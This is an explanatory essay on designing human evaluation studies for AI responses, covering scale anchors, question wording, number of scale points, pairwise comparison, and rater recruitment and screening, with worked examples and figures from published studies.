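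Google reserves its highest rating for queries with one specific result that nearly everyone wants, so responses to most queries cannot receive it. An ideal response to a request for career advice could reach only Highly Meets, the second-highest rating. The average rating therefore depends on how many of the queries have such a result.

The manual contains dozens of worked examples, each with a query, the user's intent, a result and a reason for the rating. Some of them qualify the written rules, so raters could hardly predict every rating from the definitions alone. Google tells raters to choose Fails to Meet when the user wants a specific fact and the result doesn't provide it. Yet in one example, a page that gives the speed of Novak Djokovic's serve as "over 200 km/h" gets Slightly Meets, although the user wanted his fastest recorded speed. In another, a page on which an actor guesses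 that the film *Oppenheimer* lasts "almost three hours" gets Fails to Meet, because the user would have little confidence in the answer.

Google also revises its scale anchors. It simplified the Needs Met definitions in November 2023 (Google, 2023), and the January 2025 edition of its guidelines expanded the guidance on minor interpretations, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gain 11 New Pages* (2025). After changes like these, average ratings could rise because the results improved or because the instructions changed.

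The chip company NVIDIA collected ratings of helpfulness for its HelpSteer datasets, which developers use to train models that predict human judgments. *HelpSteer* (2023) tells raters that helpfulness means "How useful and helpful the overall response is", which leaves them to decide what makes a response useful, and to whom. It defines a correct response as one that is free of factual mistakes and also "covers everything required in the instruction", so a rater has no obvious score for a response that is accurate but incomplete. Survey methodologists call this a double-barreled question, and the usual solution is to split it in two.

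### Writing anchors for one prompt

Suppose a user pastes in a 180-word draft and writes, "Can you make this email to my landlord shorter? I need the heating fixed this week." According to the draft, the heating failed on Monday and there is a baby in the apartment. The user presumably wants an email that is ready to send and will get the repair done in time. The anchors could describe how much work the response leaves for the user:

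- **5:** The user could send the email as it stands. It is much shorter and keeps the deadline and the important facts.
- **4:** The user could send it after a small correction.
- **3:** The user could keep much of it but would have to restore or rework something important.
- **2:** The response is relevant, but the user would still have to write most of the email.
- **1:** The response doesn't help with the email, or would make the repair less likely.

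The first response is a 60-word email with all the important facts and the deadline, but it misspells the landlord's name, so it gets a 4. The second is a friendly 45-word email that asks the landlord to look at the heating "when you get a chance". It leaves out the deadline and gets a 3. The third gets a 2 because it offers five sensible tips for writing concise emails but leaves the user to do the shortening.

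If the scale had labels only at the ends, one rater could defend giving the second response a 4 because the user asked for something shorter and got it, while another could defend a 2 because the deadline was the reason for writing. The anchor for 3 resolves this disagreement only because the researcher decided how much a missing deadline should lower the rating. If that decision is wrong, all the raters will make the same mistake.

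The anchors also miss some cases. A short, complete email that threatens to withhold the rent would be ready to send, even though the user never asked for a threat and might regret making it. Researchers usually find such gaps by testing the anchors on real responses before the study.

Writing separate anchors for 500 prompts is impractical, but one general set can describe how much work the response leaves the user. The user could use the response as it stands, could use it after a small correction, could use it after reworking something important, would still have to do most of the work, or gets no help at all. These anchors suit emails, code and travel plans but not expressive prompts, because someone who has just shared good news has no work left to do.

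### Rewording and agreement

An early experiment with chatbot replies suggests that wording can affect how much raters agree. In *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate possible replies in Twitter conversations. In each of two trials, 18 workers rated the same 40 replies, which gave 153 pairs of workers to compare.

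The first trial included the question "How specific is the response to some context?" Agreement was poor, with a median kappa of 0.12. Lowe and colleagues suspected that workers found the term and its description hard to understand. In the second trial they asked "How common is the response?", and kappa rose to 0.31.

They also rewrote the description and gave more intuitive examples, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the new question. The two questions also aren't quite equivalent. A reply can be unusual without having much to do with the conversation, and "common" may be easier to judge. The experiment supports testing a question before using it more than it supports any particular wording.

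Agreement rose more in NVIDIA's second dataset, but the rise has even more possible causes. For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), at least three people scored each response from 0 to 4. Early in the project, weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more heavily than small ones, was 0.465 for helpfulness. It reached 0.706 after the team clarified difficult cases in the guidelines, such as how to judge helpfulness when the prompt is unclear.

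Over the same period, the team collected up to five ratings per response and kept the three that agreed most. Their supplier also removed the work of raters who consistently disagreed with others. Both steps would raise agreement even if the guidelines had stayed the same, so the study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from clearer wording. A final filter removed responses on which raters differed by more than two points, and kappa rose again, to 0.791. About half of all the ratings collected were left out of the final dataset.

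### One overall question or several

A single overall score is cheap to collect and lets raters weigh whatever matters for a given prompt, but it doesn't show why raters chose it. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested which faults such a score reflects. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by four language models and the rest taken from existing human-written texts. One group of Prolific raters gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group answered yes-or-no questions about ten kinds of error, such as going off topic, repetition, factual mistakes and misrepresenting information in the request.

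Hosking and colleagues then used lasso regression, a method that sets the weights of weak predictors to zero, to estimate how much each error lowered the overall score. Six of the ten errors had some effect. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors and misrepresenting the request had much smaller effects. The other four each occurred in less than 1 percent of responses, too few to tell whether raters would have given lower scores because of them.

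A model can get a high overall score even if it often gets facts wrong. Researchers who also ask "Does the response contain factual errors?" can at least see how often raters noticed one.

One argument against narrow questions is that they cost more. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.30 per pair of responses for overall scores and £0.60 for the error checks. On a fixed budget, doubling the price halves the number of ratings, which would widen a confidence interval by about 40 percent if the ratings were independent.

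The additional answers may also add little new information. Lowe and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between how on-topic a reply was and its overall score. They kept only the overall question because raters agreed poorly on the other narrow ones. In HelpSteer2, correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.943. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation the two scores have in common, which is 52 percent for Lowe and colleagues and 89 percent for HelpSteer2, and some of the remaining variation is noise.

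A high correlation may mean that correct responses really are more helpful, or that raters form a general impression and let it influence every answer, which psychologists call the halo effect. Hosking and colleagues found signs of a halo effect by including responses that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory. Neither fault depends on the prompt, and the instructions told raters to judge facts independently of it.

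Asking narrow questions first can influence the overall score. Raters who checked for errors before giving an overall score gave scores that followed the errors more closely than those of raters who gave only an overall score. Hosking and colleagues conclude that the checklist had primed them. Part of the difference could have a simpler cause, since the raters without a checklist may have missed some errors and so not deducted points for them.

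The checklist changed which model ranked first. Without it, Falcon 40B averaged 3.79 and MPT 30B 3.76, a gap too small to mean much. With it, MPT led by 3.77 to 3.66. Two studies could therefore report different winners if only one used the checklist. Asking the overall question first, on its own page, keeps the checklist from affecting the answer. Lowe and colleagues tried this order and found slightly better agreement.

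In a study of intent alignment, asking raters one question about the user's intention and one about factual accuracy is probably a better use of money than asking ten narrow questions. These are the two judgments that an overall score is most likely to mix together. The accuracy question helps only if raters can find the errors.

### Confident wording, length and flattery

Hosking and colleagues tested whether the style of a response affects how many errors raters notice. They gave language models hidden instructions to respond cautiously or assertively, or in simple or complex language, and collected 1,500 responses. Crowd raters checked the responses for errors and were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked a subset of 300 themselves. The percentages below are the share of responses in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

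| Style | Crowd raters | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd raters thought the assertive responses were the most accurate, but the researchers found them the least accurate. The cautious responses tended to be shorter, so they may have contained fewer claims that could be wrong. Misrepresentation of the request followed the same pattern, with crowd raters finding it in 2.6 percent of assertive responses and the researchers in 19.3 percent.

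The researchers' figures are imprecise because 300 responses across five styles leave only about 60 for each. The 24.6 percent figure has a margin of error of about 11 points. The researchers also knew what they were testing. But even if the cautious and assertive responses had contained errors equally often, the crowd raters marked errors less than a third as often in the assertive ones.

These results also complicate the earlier finding that factual errors barely lower an overall score. If crowd raters miss most factual errors, many of the responses they marked as accurate contained errors. Comparing responses with and without errors would then understate how much an error lowers the score when someone notices it. Raters may care a lot about accuracy but fail to check it.

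Responses rated as more assertive also received higher overall scores (correlation 0.68). Hosking and colleagues note that assertiveness may raise the overall score, or a good response may seem more assertive to raters. Users sometimes want an assertive response. A product description, for example, should sound persuasive, and a rater who rewards that is judging intent alignment correctly. But confidence makes a wrong answer about medicines worse, because the user is more likely to believe it.

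Length has no consistent effect across these studies. Hosking and colleagues' raters preferred longer responses until they became repetitive. In NVIDIA's data, the correlation between length and helpfulness was 0.20 in the first dataset and 0.08 in the second, where responses were three times as long on average. Lowe and colleagues report that people favored shorter chatbot replies, which are often generic enough to suit any conversation, but the correlation they give, 0.27, is positive, which would mean the opposite. A longer response can be better because the user wanted detail, so a preference for length isn't always a bias.

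Flattery and formatting are harder to detect from scores alone. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used a language model to sort the reasons raters wrote for preferring one response to another. It found that 5.9 percent of the reasons mentioned style and 1.4 percent mentioned sycophantic factors, such as how closely a response echoed the prompt. The paper takes this as a sign that its instructions had focused raters on substance. But it also cites earlier studies in which such factors substantially influenced human judgments. Raters may not realize that they scored a response higher because it agreed with the user, and few would write that down as their reason.

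An experiment can measure how flattery influences scores without relying on what raters report. Researchers could take a response with a known error, write a plain version and a flattering one with the same facts, and show each rater one of the two at random. The difference between the average scores would be the effect of the flattery. Hosking and colleagues came close to this design for assertiveness, but their models wrote a new response in each style, so the facts changed along with the tone.

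## Scale points, sliders and side-by-side comparison

The anchors for the landlord email describe five levels. The researcher could have written three or seven instead, offered a slider from 0 to 100, or shown raters two emails and asked which was better. The choice affects how finely raters can express an opinion, how much work each judgment takes and what the final number means.

### How many points

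Raters whose opinion falls between two points have to round. On a three-point scale, the email that misspells the landlord's name and the email that leaves out the deadline might both get the middle score, and the average scores would not show a difference that every rater noticed. More points reduce this rounding error but not the other sources of variation in ratings.

Adding points to a scale reduces rounding error, and by a rough calculation most of the benefit comes from moving from three points to five. Suppose raters have an exact opinion between 1 and 5 and choose the nearest available point. If the points are *d* apart, rounding adds about *d*²/12 to the variance of a rating. That is 0.33 for three points, 0.08 for five, 0.04 for seven and almost nothing for 100. In Hota and Jokinen's experiment, which used five points, the variance between raters and the variance specific to individual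 ratings added up to 0.76, including the 0.08 from rounding. With three points the total would have been about 1.01, and the researchers would have needed a third more ratings than with five to estimate a response's score equally well. With seven points they would have needed 6 percent fewer, and with 100 points 11 percent fewer.

Even the small gain from 100 points depends on raters having opinions that exact. *In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023) compared scales with 3, 6 and 101 levels (0 to 100). About 600 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged the truthfulness of 180 statements by American and Australian politicians. Ten workers rated each statement on each scale. Each worker used one scale and had to find a web page to support every judgment. The task included two gold questions, one obviously true statement and one obviously false. To pass the quality checks, workers had to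 give the false statement the lower score and spend at least two seconds on each item.

| | 3 levels | 6 levels | 101 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 35% | 33% | 25% |
| Abandoned it | 53% | 52% | 53% |
| Failed the quality checks | 12% | 14% | 22% |
| Gave the obviously false statement the lowest score | 44% | 34% | 27% |
| Gave the obviously true statement the highest score | 45% | 39% | 24% |

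Workers using the 101-level scale were no more likely to give up, but they failed the checks more often, even though the checks were easier to pass by chance. Someone answering at random scores the false statement below the true one almost 50 percent of the time with 101 levels, compared with 33 percent with three, because ties are rarer. Soprano suggests that workers may have been less comfortable with the finest scale.

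Workers also left much of the 101-level scale unused. Multiples of 10 made up 35 percent of their scores, compared with 11 percent if they had used all levels equally, and 23 percent of scores were exactly 0, 50 or 100. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.07 and 0.13 on all three scales, barely above chance, and the crowd's averages matched professional fact-checkers' verdicts about equally well on each. On every scale, workers had trouble separating "false" from "pants on fire", the two lowest of the six levels that the American fact-checkers used. Checking a politician's claim is harder than judging most chatbot responses, so the low agreement may not carry over to ratings of intent alignment. Still, the experiment showed no sign that the 101-level scale captured anything the six-level scale missed.

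Raters can leave the middle of a short scale mostly unused too. In *IntelliAsk*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) judged questions that AI models and human reviewers had asked about research papers. They first rated each question from 1 to 5 on three criteria: how much thought it demanded, whether it cited evidence from the paper, and whether it dealt with the paper's actual content. A quarter of the way through, more than 85 percent of the ratings were 1s or 5s, so they switched to yes or no.

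The paper's own authors were the raters in that pilot, so it provides little evidence of how a crowd would use the scale. The criteria were also close to yes-or-no questions, since a question either cites evidence or doesn't. Intent alignment has more natural middle cases, such as an email that the user could send after fixing one word. Researchers can easily run a pilot to check whether raters use the middle points. If raters don't, the researchers may be asking a yes-or-no question, or their anchors may describe responses that the model rarely produces.

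### Neutral answers and ties

Raters choose the middle of an agreement scale, "neither agree nor disagree", for different reasons. One thinks the response is half right, another can't tell, and a third doesn't want to think about it. A scale with an even number of points has no middle option, but raters without an opinion will then pick a side more or less at random.

On a scale of how well a response does what the user meant, the middle point stands for partial success, not neutrality. Raters need it for responses such as an email that leaves out a requested deadline. A separate "can't tell" option is better for raters who can't judge the response.

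In a pairwise comparison, the neutral answer is a tie. Suppose raters prefer model A's response in 50 percent of pairs, prefer model B's in 20 percent, and see no difference in 30 percent. If ties aren't allowed and raters split those pairs evenly, A wins by 65 to 35. The ranking is the same, but readers can no longer tell that raters saw no difference in nearly a third of the pairs. Agreement also falls, because two raters who both see no difference will choose the same response only half the time.

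### Sliders and scales without an upper end

A slider gives raters fine control without a long row of buttons. In *Baby Bear*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2024) had Mechanical Turk workers judge how positive or negative 100 product reviews were, with ten ratings per review on each type of scale. The intraclass correlation, the share of variance in the ratings that comes from real differences between the reviews, was 0.74 for both a seven-point scale and a slider, and 0.64 for a blank line on which workers clicked. The slider was the quickest to use, but its average scores were no closer to the reviewers' own star ratings than those from the seven-point scale.

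The slider did have an advantage when each review had only one rating. Those ratings came closer to a ranking that Han and colleagues had built more laboriously, by having workers pick the most positive and most negative of four reviews at a time. But a slider's starting position can influence the answer.

Agreement between workers depended far more on what they were judging than on the type of scale. When Han and colleagues used the same slider for chatbot replies, the correlation between workers' ratings was only about 0.3.

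Magnitude estimation uses a scale with no upper limit. Raters see a reference text with a fixed score, such as 100, and score another text 200 if they think it is twice as good or 50 if they think it is half as good. In *RankME*, Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018) added a direct comparison by having raters score several texts together against the reference. They tested this combined method, also called RankME, on texts that three systems had written from structured data. Three crowd workers rated each of 300 texts. The intraclass correlations below come from the version of the experiment where workers judged each quality in a separate task.

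| Quality | Six-point scale | Magnitude estimation | RankME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Overall quality | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Informativeness | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Informativeness is the closest of these to intent alignment, because workers checked whether the text included all the useful information they could see in the data. The format made little difference for informativeness. When workers judged all three qualities in one task, the six-point scale even had the highest figure, 0.93 against 0.72 for RankME. Changing the format seems to help most when raters have no clear standard to check a text against. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) later used RankME to compare 20 systems and a baseline.

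Santhanam and Shaikh (2019), in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, made a similar comparison using chatbot replies in 50 Reddit conversations. Each of four groups of 40 workers used a different format: a six-point scale, RankME with the human reply fixed at 100, a variant of RankME in which a formula set the reference value, or a ranking from best to worst. They concluded that the six-point scale produced the lowest consistency and agreement.

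Their figures support only the part about agreement. "Agreement" here drops when one rater is more generous than another, but "consistency" doesn't. The six-point scale had the lowest agreement, at 0.59 for readability and 0.77 for coherence, compared with at least 0.75 and 0.80 for the other formats. But its consistency was 0.75 for readability, the same as for ranking, and 0.83 for coherence, higher than for two of the other three formats. Much of its disadvantage therefore came from differences in generosity, which a ranking can't show because every rater has to assign the same set of ranks.

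RankME had the highest agreement between raters, at 0.92 to 0.95, but these figures may make it look better than it is. The correlation between readability and coherence scores was 0.79 with RankME, compared with 0.1 on the six-point scale. Santhanam and Shaikh suspect that the reference value of 100 influenced both scores. If so, raters agreed more closely but were worse at telling the two qualities apart. Raters using RankME also needed about 43 minutes instead of 33.

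### Scoring one response or choosing between two

Pairwise comparison removes differences in generosity too. In a simple model, the score that a rater gives a response is

*s* = *q* + *b* + *e*

where *q* is the quality of the response, *b* is the rater's generosity and *e* is the error specific to that rating. A rater who compares two responses is judging the difference between their scores:

(*q*₁ + *b* + *e*₁) − (*q*₂ + *b* + *e*₂) = (*q*₁ − *q*₂) + (*e*₁ − *e*₂)

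The rater's generosity cancels in a comparison. If *Q*, *B* and *E* are the variances of the three terms, real differences in quality make up *Q*/(*Q* + *B* + *E*) of the variance in scores and *Q*/(*Q* + *E*) of the variance in comparisons. With Hota and Jokinen's figures for relevance, the share is 11 percent for scores and 14 percent for comparisons.

That is a modest gain, and researchers can get it from pointwise ratings by having the same raters score both models and taking the difference. Comparison may help more than the statistical model predicts, though, because seeing two responses together can reduce rating errors. A rater might not notice that an email lacks a deadline until they see one in the email beside it. A five-point scale is also too coarse to record some differences between responses that both deserve a 4.

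Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 experts, five for each of three categories of Chinese painting, to score 50 paintings in their category from 1 to 5 and to compare the same paintings in pairs. Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when raters produce identical rankings, averaged 0.795 for the comparisons and 0.697 for the scores. Agreement was higher for the comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and aesthetic quality, and the gain tended to be largest for subjective qualities such as artistic conception.

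The comparisons also took 45,900 judgments, about 12 times as many as the scores. Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage remained when they used equal numbers of each. Part of the advantage may come from the short scale, since an expert with only five scores can't put 50 paintings in a full order. The two formats can still lead to similar results. In one dataset in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), experts' direct scores correlated at 0.85 with scores calculated from human comparisons.

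What comparisons can't show is whether any of the responses are good. Researchers often turn comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that response A beats response B depends only on the difference between their scores, *a* and *b*:

*P*(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*b* − *a*))

In this formula, *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.72. Adding 10 to both scores leaves every probability unchanged, so you can't tell from the data whether two responses are both excellent or both terrible.

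A win rate can be misleading by itself. Sharma and colleagues trained a model to ask questions about research papers, and in side-by-side comparisons people preferred its questions to those of three other models 81 to 96 percent of the time. Yet on average its questions met only 0.66 of the three criteria, compared with 1.57 for questions by human reviewers.

A win rate against a particular model means little once nobody uses that model. Pointwise scores can in principle be compared between studies, because a new model can be scored without new ratings of the old ones. This works only if the later study keeps the same question, anchors and mix of prompts and recruits similar raters.

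The number of possible comparisons also grows quickly with the number of models. Ten models produce 45 pairs of responses to every prompt but only ten responses to score. Researchers can reduce the work by comparing each model with a single baseline or by sampling pairs. Zhao and colleagues used half the possible pairs of paintings, and a trial suggested that this would give almost the same ranking as using all of them (a correlation of 0.986).

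### Crowd comparisons in CrowdRAG-25

The largest of these experiments with crowd workers concerns retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches for documents and writes a response based on them. *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues, 2025) describes CrowdRAG-25, which covers 65 search topics with six responses each, three by people and three by GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Each response was about 250 words long and written as a bulleted list, an essay or a news article.

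The six responses to each topic make 15 pairs, or 975 across all topics, and 377 of these also appeared in reverse order. Gienapp and colleagues recruited 420 Prolific workers whose main language was English and who had completed at least 500 earlier tasks with an approval rate above 99 percent. Five workers judged each pair on seven questions, which produced 47,320 judgments. One question, "Which response better answers the query?", is close to intent alignment. Others covered style, breadth and depth, and the last asked which response was better overall. Workers could give a neutral answer to every question except the last. They earned $5.50 for a questionnaire of 15 pairs, which took about 25 minutes.

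Agreement was low, with Krippendorff's alpha averaging 0.19 over the seven questions and also reaching only 0.19 on the question of which response better answered the query. Gienapp and colleagues then estimated each worker's competence with MACE, a statistical method that infers workers' reliability from the pattern of their answers. They removed the judgments of roughly the weakest quarter of workers, always keeping at least three judgments per pair, and the average alpha rose to 0.41.

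Some of the remaining disagreement came from responses that were too alike. For 290 pairs, about a fifth of the total, most of the questions had no answer with at least three of the five votes. Three of the researchers judged 30 of these pairs and hardly agreed either, with an average alpha of 0.03. They chose the neutral answer more often than the crowd workers, who tended to avoid it. Without the 290 pairs, alpha was 0.48 among the more competent workers, but this result is partly circular because the researchers had chosen those pairs for their low agreement.

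Gienapp and colleagues also ran a pointwise pilot to check whether comparisons were worth the extra effort. Five workers scored each of 47 responses on the same seven qualities, using four-point scales with labels such as "very basic", "somewhat basic", "somewhat detailed" and "very detailed". After the same kind of correction for competence, alpha averaged only 0.21. Gienapp and colleagues conclude that pairwise comparison is substantially more reliable.

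The pilot is weak evidence for such a general conclusion. It cost $204.75 at $10.50 per questionnaire, so it included at most 19 questionnaires, and one or two unusual workers could have changed the result noticeably. Gienapp and colleagues give no confidence interval for either alpha.

Alpha also depends on how much the responses differ. Suppose two raters each give 95 percent of responses a 3 and a random 5 percent a 4. They will agree about 90 percent of the time, but alpha will be close to 0 because chance alone would produce that much agreement. If most of the 47 responses were of similar quality, a low alpha would be hard to avoid. The pairwise study included some large contrasts, such as the one between GPT-4o's bulleted lists, which did best overall, and the human-written news articles, which did worst.

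The correction for competence also complicates the comparison. MACE has no answer key, so it judges workers largely by how well their answers match everyone else's. It gives careless workers low competence estimates, but it can also do this to a careful worker who reads the query differently from the majority. As in HelpSteer2, removing such workers raises agreement whether or not accuracy improves. Both formats were corrected this way, so the correction can't explain the whole gap. But it may have raised agreement more for one format than the other, and Gienapp and colleagues don't report the pointwise alpha before the correction.

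CrowdRAG-25 and the experiment on paintings make it likely that people agree more when they compare responses than when they score them one at a time. The size of the difference is uncertain, and so is the cost. In CrowdRAG-25, the average cost was about 8 cents per comparison and 12 cents per pointwise score. For a topic with six responses, that comes to about $41 for all 15 pairs and $26 for six sets of scores.

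### Combining scores and comparisons

Studies from 2025 and 2026 use different formats. Hegemann and colleagues had users score designs from 1 to 5, Sharma and colleagues combined yes-or-no criteria with comparisons, and other studies use hybrids.

In one hybrid method, raters see two responses together and score each. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), three raters saw the full task, a checklist of its requirements and two anonymous responses in random order. They gave each response five scores from 1 to 5 for writing quality. Researchers can average such scores and also see which response did better in each pair. However, the scores may depend on the pairing, since a mediocre response looks better beside a terrible one. In *MENLO* (2025), AI judges that graded two responses together matched human preferences better than those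 that graded one at a time, but people may not benefit in the same way.

In another hybrid, raters compare two responses and rate how much better one is. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 Prolific users compared two responses to each query from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to stored facts about the user and one without. The five options ran from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better".

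Ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response again in 73.9 percent of the 46 comparisons where they had first called it much better, and in 58.6 percent of the 29 where they had called it slightly better. The researchers tested their preference-predicting model only on the clear preferences. This was a reasonable precaution, but the groups are so small that the difference between the two rates could be due to chance. Someone choosing among the five options at random would pick the same side again 40 percent of the time, so even the slight preferences probably contained some information.

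Researchers can also collect scores and comparisons separately and combine them. Zhao and colleagues used the paintings whose scores the experts agreed on most closely as fixed points on a scale from 1 to 5, then used the comparisons to place the other paintings. Two methods of calculating the scores differed by an average of 0.16 of a point with the fixed points and 0.28 without them. A study of intent alignment could do the same by having several raters score a small set of responses against detailed anchors, then comparing new responses with members of that set.

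## Recruiting, screening and monitoring raters

Clear anchors and a suitable format don't help if a rater doesn't read the response. Researchers therefore test candidates before a study and check raters' work while it runs. These controls also affect the average score, because they determine whose ratings are included.

### Where raters come from

Many of the crowd studies described so far recruited raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The marketplace closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon's *FAQs*, so nobody can repeat those studies with the same pool of workers. Kauffman (2026) writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that more than 500,000 people had once signed up. Kauffman did the work full-time and describes it as typically underpaid. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* puts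 the pay at a few cents a task. Amazon called the site "a venue" in its terms of use and said it was not involved in tasks that others posted, so researchers had to do most of the screening and training themselves.

Prolific is also an open platform, but it specializes in research studies. Researchers can filter workers by details such as age, first language and education. Figures in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) add up to about 168,000 active workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada.

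Managed vendors such as Scale AI and Mercor recruit and supervise raters for clients. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* describes how the remaining human work is shifting toward specialized companies like these. Researchers can also hire people individually, as OpenAI did for part of its InstructGPT team, and some AI companies employ their own trainers. One Canadian graduate joined xAI to train its chatbot Grok after months of seeking entry-level media work, according to Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*.

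| Source | Screening | Pay | Contact with the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk (until 2026) | Mostly up to the researcher | Often a few cents a task | Possible, but many researchers had none |
| Prolific | Filters for background and past work, plus the researcher's own tests | About £9 an hour in the ToMigo study and $13 in CrowdRAG-25 | Usually brief |
| Managed vendor | The vendor tests candidates, sometimes with the researcher's examples | The vendor usually sets it | Mostly through the vendor |
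| Individually hired contractors | The researcher can test each person at length | The two sides agree on a rate | Direct, sometimes for months |

Direct contact with researchers lets raters ask what a scale anchor means before misapplying it many times, but it also gives researchers more opportunity to pass on their own opinions. A brief study with many Prolific workers includes a wider range of readers, but few of them will get much practice.

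### Qualification tests

The easiest way to screen workers is by their past approval rate. CrowdRAG-25 required at least 99 percent, which is less strict than it sounds because researchers on Prolific approve nearly everything. In the records that Sehgal and colleagues analyzed, researchers approved 99.7 percent of the submissions on which they made a decision and in which the worker had no visible help from ChatGPT. A minimum approval rate can exclude people with an unusual number of rejections, but meeting it is little evidence that someone can judge a response.

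In 2021, Marzena Karpinska, Nader Akoury and Mohit Iyyer tested such filters in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*. They had Mechanical Turk workers and English teachers rate stories written by a language model or by people. The teachers' ratings distinguished the two kinds of story by quality, but the workers' ratings did not, even with strict qualification filters. The workers did better when they saw a model's story beside a human one, probably because the human story gave them a standard for comparison. The paper also surveyed 45 studies of open-ended text generation and found that the vast majority left out crucial details of their Mechanical Turk tasks.

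A test of the actual task is more informative. Researchers score a few examples themselves, ask candidates to rate the same examples, and admit those whose ratings are close enough. This catches people who have misunderstood the scale's anchors or can't follow the language of the prompts. But it favors candidates who think like the researchers. For example, if the researchers gave a 5 to a casual answer to "Is coffee good for you?", the test counts against a candidate who rates it lower because they reasonably imagine a user with high blood pressure.

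### HELM Instruct

*HELM Instruct*, a 2024 Stanford project by Zhang, Mai and colleagues, shows this kind of screening in detail. The project collected responses from four models, all now obsolete, to instructions from seven existing collections. Raters answered five multiple-choice questions about each response, on helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness. Each answer option corresponded to a score from 1 to 5. Helpfulness and completeness come closest to intent alignment.

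The researchers invited 19 Mechanical Turk workers who had done well in an earlier study and tested them on 17 examples. A rating counted as correct if it fell within one point of the researchers' label, so 2, 3 and 4 were all correct when the label was 3. The researchers kept the 16 workers who scored above 85 percent, monitored their work and gave them personal feedback. Scale AI used the same 17 examples to recruit a second pool of workers, who also had to remain accurate on hidden test cases throughout the study.

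The one-point allowance permits reasonable disagreement but still excludes almost anyone who clicks at random, because a random rating has a 60 percent chance of landing within one point of a 2, 3 or 4, and a 40 percent chance for a 1 or a 5. But a candidate who always answers 4 is marked correct whenever the label is 3, 4 or 5, and will fail only if at least 15 percent of the labels are 1s or 2s. Two people can also pass while differing by two points on the same response, if one consistently rates one point too high and the other one point too low.

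Each pool supplied two ratings per response. On Mechanical Turk, the two ratings together cost $0.76 plus fees. The researchers calculate that this pays $22.80 an hour if a worker evaluates one response a minute, which is fast for reading an instruction and a response and answering five questions. At two minutes each, the pay would be $11.40 an hour. With at most 100 instructions from each collection, the 16 workers shared up to 5,600 evaluations, or about 350 each, so one person's habits could noticeably affect the results.

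The study also used two AI judges, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. Across individual responses and all five criteria, correlations between pairs of evaluators ranged from 0.48 to 0.72. GPT-4's scores correlated at 0.66 with the Mechanical Turk workers' scores and 0.56 with the Scale workers'. Claude's correlations with the same two groups were 0.50 and 0.48.

The correlation between the two human pools was in the same range, so it was at most 0.72. Their scores therefore shared at most 52 percent of their variation, although both pools had taken the same test. Some of the rest is noise, since averaging two ratings per response doesn't remove much of it. The evaluators differed most on conciseness and understandability, where personal taste probably matters more.

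When Zhang, Mai and colleagues averaged the scores within each collection of instructions, GPT-4's correlation rose to 0.85 with the Mechanical Turk workers and 0.90 with the Scale workers.

### Gold questions and attention checks

A rater who was careful in the test may get bored later. To detect this, researchers mix gold questions, which have a known answer, into the real work. They choose responses whose score is hard to dispute, such as a recipe in reply to a request for career advice. They decide in advance how far a rating may differ from the known answer and how many misses they will accept, and they remove or retrain raters who miss too many.

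Suppose a study has five gold questions, each with a correct score of 1 or 5, and accepts ratings within one point. A careful rater gets each question right 95 percent of the time, and someone clicking at random does so 40 percent of the time. Requiring raters to pass all five admits only 1 percent of the random clickers, but it also rejects 23 percent of the careful raters. Allowing one miss admits 98 percent of the careful raters and 9 percent of the random clickers. More gold questions would separate the two groups better, but the study would have to pay for more ratings that don't measure the model.

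Borderline gold questions can change the result of a study because their labels depend on the researcher's opinion. In the small table of invented ratings, raters A, B and C gave response 5 scores of 1, 3 and 2. If the researcher uses that response as a gold question with a label of 2 and a one-point allowance, all three raters pass and the overall mean stays at 3.83. With a label of 1, rater B fails, and the mean of the remaining ratings is 3.69. With a label of 3, rater A fails and the mean is 3.94, a quarter of a point higher than with a label of 1.

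An attention check can be as simple as a line in the instructions that tells raters to choose 2 for the next item, whatever they think of it. This catches people who don't read the instructions, and raters don't have to share the researcher's judgment to pass. But passing shows only that a rater read that line. Experienced workers may learn to look for such lines and skim everything else, and a conscientious rater can miss one in a long session. Removing raters who fail also makes the sample less representative if people who find the text hard to read fail more often.

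### Time limits

Researchers can also reject ratings that are submitted too quickly. The threshold should depend on the length of the response, since reading 250 words takes about a minute at an ordinary pace. A two-second minimum, like the one in Soprano's experiment, catches only people who click without looking.

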